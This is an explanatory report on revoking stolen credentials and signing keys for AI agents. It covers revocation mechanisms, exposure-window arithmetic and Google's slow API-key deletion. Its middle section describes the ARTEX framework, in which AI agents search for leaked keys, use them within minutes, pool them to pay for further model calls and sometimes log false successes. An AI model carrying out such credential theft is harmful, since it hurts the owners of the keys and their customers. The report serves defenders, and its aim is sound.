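# Revoking compromised credentials and signing keys for AI agents and deployed models

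## What revocation does and why it takes time

Revocation means declaring a credential or cryptographic key invalid before it expires, and getting every system that accepts it to refuse it. The practice is older than AI, but companies now give many of these secrets to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling outside tools. An agent needs secrets to read a mailbox, query a database or pay for another model's output. Developers use other secrets to sign software, so that a computer can tell a genuine application or model from a forgery. Once a thief has copied a secret, the owner can only make the copy worthless. Someone has to notice the theft, tell the right party, cancel the secret and reach every system that still accepts it. Each step takes time, and software using the stolen secret can act many times a second until the last system refuses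 it.

### What a thief can do with each kind of secret

A credential is a secret or signed token that lets software prove it may use a service. The issuer creates the credential and can cancel it, and a verifier is any system that decides whether to accept it. Often one company does both jobs, as when a model provider issues keys to its customers and checks them on its own servers. Cancelling a credential is harder when thousands of unrelated parties run the verifiers.

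Agents mostly act through three kinds of credential. An API key is a long-lived secret string that identifies the account calling a service and usually determines who is billed, so a thief can use it to run up charges and read any data the account can read. OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, uses a short-lived access token to open the service and a longer-lived refresh token to obtain new access tokens. A stolen access token gives a thief the permissions the owner granted until it expires, while a stolen refresh token lets the thief keep obtaining new access tokens. Cloud providers also give programs their own accounts, called service identities, and anyone who takes one over gets all its permissions, which may include starting machines or creating more credentials. Most of these secrets are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without further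 proof of identity.

A signing key is a private key used to make digital signatures on software, certificates or model files. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. A thief who steals a company's application signing key can produce malware that a computer accepts as the company's own. With the key that signs model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the thief can pass off altered weights as the developer's. The private key behind a website's certificate lets the thief impersonate the site. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* notes that this also requires some control over the victim's network connection, such as the operator of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot would have.

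A service can block a stolen API key because every use of the key is a live request that the service can refuse. Revoking a stolen signing key may not stop a forged signature from being accepted, because the signature is stored in a file, possibly on a machine that never contacts the issuer. Revocation also casts doubt on everything the owner signed before the theft, unless trustworthy timestamps show which signatures came first.

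### How a verifier learns that a credential is dead

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends largely on whether the verifier can check a credential without contacting the issuer. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, contrast two designs for access tokens. A self-contained token carries everything the verifier needs to check it, so cancelling the token in the issuer's database has no effect on that check. The other kind of token points to a record held by the issuer, which the verifier must look up each time. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, face the same choice in their design for agents, and judge revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver checks a token purely offline.

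Expiry needs no message, because the issuer writes an end date into the credential and the verifier checks that date against its own clock at every use. A compromised credential stops working no later than its end date, even if a thief cuts the network. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer of free website certificates, now offers some that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and says that many verifiers stay vulnerable until a compromised certificate expires, which can take 90 days. For agents, Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes.

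Short-lived credentials need constant renewal. A five-minute token must be renewed 288 times a day, and if the issuer becomes unreachable, the legitimate agent loses access along with the thief. Let's Encrypt keeps its six-day certificates optional because some customers have not automated their renewals. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who has stolen a refresh token, since they can get a new access token each time the old one expires, until the issuer cancels the refresh token. A short lifetime therefore helps only if the issuer refuses to renew the thief's access.

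Sigstore, a service for signing software, applies expiry to signing keys. Its client creates a key pair in memory, obtains a short-lived certificate for it, signs the file and records the signature in a public, timestamped log. A verifier later checks that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The signer has no long-lived key to steal, so the weak point is instead the signer's login account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a thief who compromises that account may obtain certificates in the owner's name, and the owner is responsible for watching the log for them.

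A verifier can also check with the issuer each time a token is used. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how this works in OAuth. The verifier sends the token to the issuer, which checks whether the token has expired or the owner has revoked it, then returns whether the token is active. A revoked token fails at its next use, but every request waits for a network round trip, and the issuer must answer a query for each one.

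Browsers used to check live whether a website's certificate had been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion of these requests a month at the peak, or more than 140,000 a second. It closed the service in August 2025, partly because of this load but mainly for privacy, since each query revealed to the issuer which site a visitor at a particular network address was opening. The checks also slowed browsing, with a median delay of 100 milliseconds for a new connection, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*.

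Verifiers can reduce the load by caching the issuer's last answer, but as Richer points out, a revoked token may then keep working until that answer expires. A verifier that caches answers for ten minutes may accept a revoked token for up to ten minutes. Highly sensitive services can turn off caching and handle the extra traffic.

When the issuer does not answer, the verifier must either refuse the credential ("hard fail") or accept it ("soft fail"). Under hard fail, an outage at the issuer becomes an outage for all its customers. Firefox's default for OCSP was to wait two seconds and then accept, which Mozilla likened to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Soft fail gives little protection against a stolen website key, because a thief must control the victim's connection to use the key and can therefore also block the issuer's reply that the certificate has been revoked.

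A verifier can avoid querying the issuer live by regularly downloading a list of the serial numbers the issuer has revoked, then checking each credential locally and privately. The delay is at most the time between downloads plus the time the issuer takes to publish. These lists can be too large to download often. Mozilla counted about 3,000 active lists for website certificates, totaling 300 megabytes, which is far too much for every browser to fetch daily. Chrome used a hand-picked selection covering about 1% of revocations. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones, since roughly half of all revocations come with no stated reason. Firefox instead compresses the whole set into about 300 kilobytes a day and updates it every 12 hours.

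Twelve hours is long for an agent, but a smaller system can poll far more often. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gatekeeper between agents and cloud services that checks for revocations every five seconds. In the paper's test, the mean delay was 2.6 seconds and the longest was 5.2. A verifier cut off from the network still has its last copy of the revocation data, so someone must set a maximum age for that copy. In all 1,000 injected cases, the gatekeeper refused requests once its copy expired.

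With push, the issuer sends a notice as soon as it cancels something. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, in which the login service and the services that accept its tokens exchange security events as they happen. A service can then refuse a token that has a valid signature and has not expired. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains login standards, approved final specifications for such exchanges in September 2025, and its *CAEP-Spec August 2025* defines the notice that a session has ended.

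Push sends traffic only when something happens, but the issuer has to know every verifier and keep a channel open to each. Delivery is also not always immediate. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for its login service gives near real time as the goal but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes while events propagate. Waiting for expiry can take longer. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, says that without push the service may take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

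*Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft lets tokens in sessions that use continuous access evaluation last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because events now trigger revocation. Applications run more steadily with these longer-lived tokens, but a verifier that misses a revocation notice could keep accepting a stolen token for more than a day. A system could wait for every recipient to confirm the notice, but one unreachable recipient can then stall the whole process. Delegation, in which an agent passes some of its authority to another agent or service, often through a derived credential, adds more recipients, and several proposals for withdrawing delegated authority try to address this problem.

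### The five stages of the exposure window

These mechanisms control only the end of the exposure window, which runs from the theft of a credential until the last verifier rejects it. The window has five stages.

- Detection lasts from the theft until someone notices it. An odd bill or a scan of public code may give it away, and sometimes nothing does for months.
- Notification lasts until the news reaches a person or system able to act. Whoever finds a key in public code may have no idea whose it is.
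- Decision is the time that party takes to choose cancellation. Live products may depend on the key, and the owner may not know which.
- Execution covers finding the right credential and having the issuer cancel it.
- Propagation runs from the issuer's cancellation until it takes effect at every verifier.

Engineers can easily assume that the last stage of revocation takes no time. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that invalidation "takes place immediately", but then acknowledge that it may reach some servers before others. Google API keys, for example, have kept working for a time after deletion.

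### How much harm fits in the window

A simple product limits the damage:

*total harm ≤ rate of action × exposure window × harm per action*

The rate is the highest combined rate of everyone using the stolen credential, and the harm per action is that of the worst action it permits. If the service also enforces a quota, a fixed number of actions after which the credential stops working, the limit becomes:

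*total harm ≤ the smaller of (rate × exposure window) and quota, × harm per action*

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many unauthorised operations an agent can complete while a revocation propagates. The number is at most the agent's request rate multiplied by the length of the delay. That delay is the network delay if the revocation is pushed to the verifier, the credential's lifetime if the system relies on expiry, and the network delay plus the interval between checks if the verifier asks the issuer. In a 60-second window, a person making about one request a second gets 60 through, while an agent making 100 a second gets 6,000.

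A quota of *n* operations limits unauthorised use regardless of the agent's speed. If the holder has used *k* operations when the issuer revokes, it can perform at most *n − k* more before it needs a renewal, which the issuer refuses. In Parakhin's simulation of an agent performing 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time, revocation by expiry allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, periodic checking 2,400, push 500 and a quota of 50 allowed 50. These results confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real networks, because the simulated agent ran at constant speed with fixed delays. In another scenario, with slower agents and a chain of delegation, push allowed about 15 unauthorised operations, while a quota of 60 allowed 32.

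The simulated agent counts down its own quota and applies for renewal at zero, which a thief would have no reason to do. In a real system, the verifiers have to enforce the quota, and if several of them accept the same credential, they need a shared count. Small quotas also add delay because they require more frequent renewal. Parakhin estimates that a quota of 50 sends 2% of operations back to the issuer for renewal, and a quota of 10 sends 10%.

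This hypothetical example compares the stages. A thief copies an API key for a service that charges one cent per request. Detection takes four hours, notification one hour, decision 50 minutes, and execution and propagation five minutes each, for a total of six hours. A person using the key makes one request every ten seconds, while an AI agent makes 100 per second. Each row below changes only the listed factor.

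| Change | Exposure window | Cost if a person has the key | Cost if an agent has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 h | $21.60 | $21,600 |
| Detection falls to 1 minute | 2 h 1 min | $7.26 | $7,260 |
| Notification falls to 1 minute | 5 h 1 min | $18.06 | $18,060 |
| Decision falls to 1 minute | 5 h 11 min | $18.66 | $18,660 |
| Execution falls to 1 minute | 5 h 56 min | $21.36 | $21,360 |
| Propagation falls to 1 minute | 5 h 56 min | $21.36 | $21,360 |
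| All five stages fall to 1 minute | 5 min | $0.30 | $300 |
| A quota of 10,000 requests, no stage faster | 6 h | $21.60 | $100 |

Faster revocation makes little difference when the thief is a person. Against the agent, speeding up detection saves more than speeding up any other single stage, and faster propagation seems barely worth pursuing. That changes once the earlier stages are fast. If the first four each take a minute, a five-minute propagation delay makes up more than half of the nine-minute window and accounts for $300 of the $540 lost. Even if every stage takes only a minute, the agent spends almost fourteen times what the person spent in six hours. Limiting the agent to the person's $21.60 would require completing all five stages in under 22 seconds, which is hard to imagine if a human makes the decision. The comparison is less hypothetical than it sounds because some AI agents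 find and use leaked keys within minutes. The quota reduces losses more than speeding up all the stages together, and it works even if no one notices the theft.

The example makes quotas look more effective than they are, though, because every request in it costs the same cent, while a single real request may be enough to export a customer database. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could use the quota on the most damaging operations. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a comparable budget for an agent's extra authority and likewise cautions that the budget limits exposure rather than harm.

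### Replacing a key, and what cancellation cannot undo

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, and it is a common response to a leak. A full rotation has three steps: create the new key, install it in every program that used the old one, and cancel the old one. If an engineer stops after the second step, the thief's copy of the old key still works. Engineers are tempted to stop there because cancelling the old key breaks any forgotten script that still depends on it. Cancelling first shuts the thief out sooner, but it also stops the owner's own service until the new key is in place.

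Related credentials can also keep working after the owner revokes one. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that an issuer revoking a refresh token also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, but some issuers cannot revoke access tokens, so those tokens remain valid after the refresh token is revoked. If a thief used a stolen service identity to create new keys, those may also keep working until someone finds and revokes each one.

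Revocation affects only future use. It doesn't return money, restore a deleted database, recall a message or recover data that a thief has copied. In Parakhin's words, it "does not revoke *knowledge*": an agent that read 50 records before losing access still has their contents.

Some actions are still under way when a credential is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for certifying that a cancelled agent has stopped, including one that keeps running after cancellation or starts sub-agents just before shutdown. If an outside service offers no sound way to check a request's final state, block the request or put a time limit on it, the protocol can only return "indeterminate", because a request that will have no further effect may look the same from outside as one that will. This may be true of a payment that an agent submitted a second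 before losing its credential.

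## AI agents that find and use leaked keys within minutes

In October and November 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and the FBI described intrusions in which AI agents found working credentials and used them with little human help. Most of these reports concern ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July. The FBI said attackers were using it against organizations by August.

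The person running ARTEX states a goal in plain language. One agent breaks the goal into objectives, a planner agent assigns short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security-testing tools. The planner uses the results to choose the next tasks. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to commercial or open ones. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November.

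### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft described the fastest intrusion in a report of 5 November. An AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a client secret (in effect, an application's password) and signed in to Microsoft's login service as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud service where companies store keys and passwords. Some of its requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right version and the same secrets, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

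Five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Accounts also differ on which tool was used. Help Net Security's article places the intrusion in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

When Microsoft started timing the intrusion matters more for revocation. It counted from the start of the agent's search, which leaves out however long the secret had already been public, and the owner could have cancelled the secret at any point during that time. Once the search began, all five stages of the response had to fit into five minutes. Detection would have been hard, because a login with a valid secret looks like normal application activity and doesn't trigger alarms tuned to failed passwords. Propagation alone might have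 taken too long, since Microsoft's push notices can need up to 15 minutes to take effect. The owner would also have to replace every other credential in the key store that the agent might have read.

The FBI's alert of 13 November reports a longer time, with some intrusions going from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. This is probably not independent evidence because, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the alert summarizes 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the same figure from Microsoft for an attack by Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. That attack involved guessing passwords, with more than 151,000 failed logins, so it shows how fast an agent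 can gain control but is little evidence of how fast one can exploit leaked keys.

Microsoft says Storm-0940 also used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a software supplier, and then abused application credentials in Microsoft 365 environments. The group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised. Each of those customers then needed to learn of the intrusion and check its own credentials.

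Cloudflare, which runs a content-delivery and security network, described a stolen token that gave access to a whole account, had no rate limit and worked from any network address. Columbus Post reported that the attackers made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any returned data. A quota of ten such requests would have blocked about 390 of them.

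### Stolen keys that pay for the next search

Amazon's evidence comes largely from the attackers' own agents. The company runs MadPot, a global network of decoy servers that record what attackers do. From 3 October to 5 November, agents running on ARTEX sent requests to decoys posing as language model services. An agent has to send its instructions and notes to a model to get its next step. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the requests to the decoys included the agents' operating memory from their campaigns.

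In the campaign described in the records, agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the API keys stored in them, tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to find more. Operators told the agents to favor business sites over personal projects and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could access. Many of the targets were gateways, programs that hold an organization's keys for several model providers, so one break-in could expose several accounts.

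The agents' notes name hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached every one, and it could not verify every outcome they recorded. Language models' reports of success are sometimes false. The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for the number of victims, because the decoys captured the instructions themselves. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operators were several separate groups linked to China.

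Cancelling one stolen key protects its owner but may hardly slow such a campaign. ARTEX can switch automatically to another key or model provider when one hits its limit, according to Microsoft's analysis as told in @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. The size of the pool depends on how long keys survive:

*working keys in the pool ≈ keys added per day × average days until cancellation*

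If agents add 20 working keys a day and each lasts 30 days, the pool levels off at about 600, compared with 20 if each lasts one day. These numbers are hypothetical, and Amazon's records may support better ones. If many owners revoked keys promptly, the campaign would be harder to fund, though no single owner would gain much from the smaller pool.

Google had reported similar operations in September, before the ARTEX intrusions drew wide attention. Its threat intelligence group described an attacker, probably after money, who used an AI coding chatbot and cooperating agents to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in less than six hours. The operation compromised thousands of third-party credentials, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The attacker worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so the requests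 came from legitimate network addresses. The agents fixed technical problems without manual help.

Google found an exposed server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, with a dashboard that let its operators check and manage them. Such a list loses value as owners revoke their keys, so thieves have good reason to keep checking it. The average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, even as more sellers appeared, which suggests demand rose faster than supply. Owners can be slow to cut off even an expensive theft. A thief spent about three weeks using a model key stolen from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems.

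### How reliably and how fast agents work

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested whether a version of the agent ARTEX with no secret scanner would still find credentials. It gave the agent a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted in configuration files, old versions and side branches. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for a security assessment of the repository. In every run where it looked into the repository, the agent recovered eight of the nine credentials. It began searching 6 to 13 seconds into the run, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials.

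The 6 to 13 seconds in the test is the time the agent took to begin searching, not to find anything. The agent searched one prepared repository, which is much easier than finding a useful secret across all of GitHub. The result also covers only the runs in which the agent investigated. The underlying model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test shows discovery but not theft. GitGuardian, which gives its own account of the test in Help Net Security, gains customers when companies worry about leaked secrets, though Microsoft's case independently shows an agent taking the remaining steps.

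In the test, the agent recovered a planted key for Amazon's cloud from the code's history, even though the next saved change had removed it. A developer who deletes a leaked key and publishes the corrected file has removed it only from the current version, and the key still works until someone revokes it.

Decoys give better evidence about what happens after a theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes fake cloud credentials that thieves took and tried to use on an AI model within ten seconds of each theft. Amazon believes, again with moderate confidence, that an autonomous agent attacked one of its own decoys. The attacker tested the stolen credentials in under ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Across Amazon's AI decoys,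 the median time between a decoy going live and the first attempted exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

Attackers were quickly abusing leaked keys before ARTEX. In June 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a test key for Amazon's cloud on GitHub. Someone picked it up within minutes, and attackers later used it to make more than 75,000 model calls over two days for a sexual chatbot service, as Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports. A simple script can check a key in seconds. An agent can also work out what the key opens and recover from errors, which used to require a person.

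The recorded agents were also much slower than the one in the earlier cost example, which made 100 requests a second. Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes is about one every eight seconds. At one cent per action, a six-hour theft at that pace would cost about $27, close to the $21.60 for a person and far below the $21,600 for the hypothetical agent. The comparison is rough, because one action may involve many requests, and an agent can start a program that runs much faster than it does. Storm-0940's password guessing peaked at 2,900 failures a minute, or 48 a second. Still, much of the agents' advantage in these cases seems to come from moving between steps without a break, and less from request volume. That makes the time before a key is first used especially valuable to defenders.

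### Whether revocation has lost the race

GitGuardian claims in the title of its article that agents hunt leaked secrets faster than teams can revoke them. The evidence mostly supports this for teams that handle each leak by hand. A company that sends each leaked key through a ticket queue and changes production systems once a week cannot respond within Microsoft's five minutes or the FBI's three hours.

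Some compromised keys stay valid for so long that the attacker's speed hardly matters. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports researchers' claims that attackers stole secrets from Microsoft's automated build system in mid-May 2026, that Microsoft never replaced them, and that the attackers used them about a month later to compromise 73 of its repositories. Microsoft confirmed that it had removed some repositories while it investigated possible malicious content, but did not address the secrets in its published statement. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX case, linked to the security company Barracuda, in which intruders started from an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected them. This was probably the easiest kind of key to revoke, provided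 someone knew it existed, because cancelling an unused key breaks nothing.

In other cases the damage happens too fast for a person to stop. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion in which an attacker controlled two service identities. The attacker used one to explore the victim's cloud for about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, including a main burst of deletions that lasted about seven minutes. A secret for one of the identities had appeared in a public GitHub post, but Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker got in that way. The victim had a realistic chance to notice the intrusion and revoke the credentials during the long exploration, but almost none during the burst of deletions. Locks that the victim had already placed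 on some resources blocked part of the destruction without anyone having to react.

Defenders also automate the search for leaked keys. GitHub scans public repositories for secrets for free, including their full history, and raises an alert when it finds one. In its documentation, GitHub tells owners to replace the exposed credential immediately. It can also pass a match to the company that issued the key, which can then decide whether to cancel it. GitGuardian also scans public code and has sent nearly 12 million warning emails to around 6 million developers. These systems speed up detection and notification, but after an alert or email, a person still has to decide whether to cancel the key and then do it.

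In Permiso's 2024 experiment, Amazon's cloud division found the test key on GitHub and warned Permiso the same day, 25 June. It did not apply a quarantine policy, which restricts what a leaked key may do, until 1 August, 37 days later. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* dates the start of the heavy use to about 40 days after the leak. If those dates are right, the 75,000 model calls came around the time of the quarantine or just after it, and the policy apparently did not stop them. Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is fair, because Permiso left the key active on purpose and a normal owner might have cancelled it on the first day. This is also a single case, and Amazon may respond faster now, but it does not support the idea that automatic scanning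 leads to automatic cancellation.

An issuer has reason to hesitate before cancelling a leaked key, because it usually can't tell which of the owner's products depend on it. Cancelling the key could take down a hospital's booking system, for example. GitGuardian advises owners to find out what depends on a credential before replacing it, and afterwards to look for new keys, accounts or permissions that an intruder may have created. Both checks take time. While the owner investigates, the issuer could immediately limit the key's spending or block its most dangerous uses, which is roughly the purpose of a quarantine. The restriction has to cover whatever thieves want the key for, including calls to AI models.

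Many leaked keys are never cancelled. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub changes during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it tested them again in January 2026, at least three years later. This isn't the share of all leaked keys that stay valid, because GitGuardian had to find a key working before counting it and may have missed keys that issuers cancelled within minutes. Some of these keys may also open nothing of value. Even so, an agent that searches old code will probably find keys that still work.

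An issuer could cancel a newly published key before an agent searches the repository containing it, if the issuer scans each change as it appears and cancels matches without waiting for a person. Judging by Permiso's bait key, it would have to do so within minutes. Scanning public code may not help with the keys that Amazon saw agents taking from exposed AI applications, because those keys may never appear there. In that case, the issuer or owner must notice the theft from how the thief uses the key, and the thief may test it within seconds.

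Agents leave conspicuous traces. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that attack frameworks like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", since they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. An owner can detect them by planting decoy credentials beside real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use a decoy, so a single attempt is a strong sign of theft and could trigger automatic revocation of the real keys stored nearby. With hrbrmstr's decoys, that signal would have come within ten seconds. The agency warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth, and an agent that checks fewer keys more carefully would give owners less warning.

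## Google API keys that kept working after deletion

Even if an owner notices a theft within seconds and deletes the key, the thief can keep using it until all of the issuer's servers stop accepting it, and a large issuer has many servers. In May 2026 Aikido, a company that sells security-testing software, published measurements of this delay at Google. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports that deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes.

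### How a billing label became a secret

For years Google did not treat most of these keys as secrets. A standard Google API key, which begins with "AIza", ties a request to a customer's project for billing and quotas. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, the key does not identify the caller, so Google cannot use it to check their permissions. Developers routinely put such keys in the public code of web pages, for example to display a map. Google's *Understanding API key leaks* tells people who report leaks that "Not every API key is meant to be a secret."

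When a customer turned on the API for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, their project's existing keys could gain access to it without warning. Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked secrets, found 2,863 live keys on the public internet that could access Gemini, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Anyone who copied one could read the owner's uploaded files and cached data, and run up model charges on the owner's account. Owners who had published these keys on Google's old advice now had an urgent reason to delete them.

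### Ten keys, deleted and then used

Aikido ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each trial, researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, with a shortest time of nearly 8 minutes and a longest of nearly 23. A spot check a few weeks later gave similar results, so a temporary network fault is unlikely to explain the delays.

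Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The researchers then ran five more trials with machines in three Google Cloud regions, all using the same deleted key at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests succeeded from the eastern United States, 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was 22% from Southeast Asia and about 49% from each of the other two regions. Leon had expected the distant machines to lose access later, and could not tell from outside Google why they lost it sooner.

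The ten trials show a long delay but do not establish its maximum, which could exceed the 23 minutes observed. The researchers kept their request rate low to limit the load on Google's systems, and do not know whether more frequent requests would have kept succeeding for longer. They also tested only new keys, and a key that a busy product has used for years might behave differently. Aikido benefits from alarming findings, but any Google Cloud customer could repeat the test cheaply.

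### Why deletion spreads slowly

Leon attributes the delay to eventual consistency, a design in which a change reaches a system's servers gradually. Servers around the world keep copies of the data that shows which keys are valid so that they can answer quickly. Deleting a key changes the main record, but each server keeps accepting the key until its copy is updated. A thief whose request fails at an updated server may therefore succeed on the next try if that request reaches a server with an old copy.

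Google could avoid stale copies by having every server check one central record on every call, but this would slow calls and make them depend on the record being reachable. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 150 milliseconds for a reply from a record in Virginia, roughly 15,000 kilometers away. An agent making 50 such calls in a row would wait at least 7.5 seconds in total. If the record were unreachable 0.1% of the time and servers refused every key they could not check, customers would lose service for about 43 minutes a month.

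Google could also refresh the copies more often, but refreshing them every five seconds instead of every 20 minutes would take 240 times as many fetches. These drawbacks can justify some delay, but probably not 23 minutes. Aikido also tested keys for Google service accounts (Google's version of service identities), which stopped working about five seconds after deletion. A newer type of Gemini key, which begins with "AQ.", took about a minute. Google operates both types at large scale, so the slow deletion of standard keys seems more likely to be left over from when they were billing labels than to reflect a technical limit.

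### What a thief gains from the delay

An agent sending four requests a second with a stolen key would make 4 × 60 × 23 = 5,520 attempts in the full 23 minutes after the owner deletes the key. The number that succeed depends on how many reach servers with old copies of the key, and Aikido's measurements vary widely.

| Success rate applied to all 23 minutes | Where Aikido measured it | Successful requests |
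|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lowest trial, one minute after deletion | 276 |
| 22% | Southeast Asia, median over the whole delay | 1,214 |
| 49% | Eastern US and western Europe, median over the whole delay | 2,705 |
| 79% | Highest trial, one minute after deletion | 4,361 |

The middle rows are the better guide because the 5% and 79% rates each come from a single minute, in different trials, and neither is likely to have held for 23 minutes. The middle rows still combine the longest delay in one experiment with success rates from another. With the median delay of 16 minutes, the same agent would make 3,840 attempts, of which 845 would succeed at the lower regional rate and 1,882 at the higher one.

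A low success rate protects the owner less than it seems to, because a program can retry. At a 5% success rate, an agent sending four requests a second gets through about once every five seconds on average, which may be enough to download a confidential file. The agents that Amazon recorded were slower, at about one action every eight seconds. At that pace, an agent would make about 170 attempts in 23 minutes, and roughly 40 to 85 would succeed at the regional rates. Even the shortest delay in Aikido's trials was longer than the five minutes that Microsoft's fastest intruder took to go from searching for a key to taking data.

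As in the earlier cost example, slow detection usually adds more to the bill than slow propagation. A Reddit user cited by The Hacker News claimed that a stolen Google key had cost $82,314 over two days in February 2026. If the thief spent evenly over 48 hours, a 23-minute delay in revocation would account for about $660.

### The dispute with Google

Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to regard the delay as a known property of the system and not a security issue. Google publicly acknowledges that its system for managing permissions is eventually consistent, and Google Cloud warns that restoring a deleted key may take a few minutes to propagate. The design also gives customers faster and more reliable services every day, while few of them ever need to delete a stolen key in a hurry.

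Aikido objects most strongly to what Google told owners. The dialog for deleting a key read, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Google then removed the key from the owner's list without indicating that some servers still accepted it. Owners could not speed up the revocation or confirm that it had finished. According to Leon, Google's public warning about eventual consistency did not specifically cover API keys. An owner who believed the dialog might stop watching the account while a thief was still copying files.

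Aikido has the better case. Even if Google had good reasons for the delay, it could have corrected the dialog without rebuilding anything. The delay also undermines the common precaution of creating a key for a single agent task and deleting it afterward. A key for a two-minute task could work for 25 minutes in total.

On 22 May, a day after press coverage began, Google reopened the report and classed it as P0, its highest bug priority. Some accounts, including TechRadar's *You have no way to revoke it faster*, cover only Google's earlier refusal. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports the reversal but gives no date for a fix. Until someone repeats the test, owners of standard keys should assume the delay remains.

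Google has meanwhile been moving Gemini customers to the newer keys, called auth keys. Truffle Security (2026) reports that the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June, and that Google planned to end support for all standard keys there by September. Auth keys work through a service account and by default give access only to the Gemini API. In a copy of its instructions published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google also promises "fast-acting leaked key enforcement", meaning that it quickly blocks keys that its own systems find exposed. This could stop a leaked key without waiting for its owner to notice and decide what to do, a delay that faster deletion would not remove.

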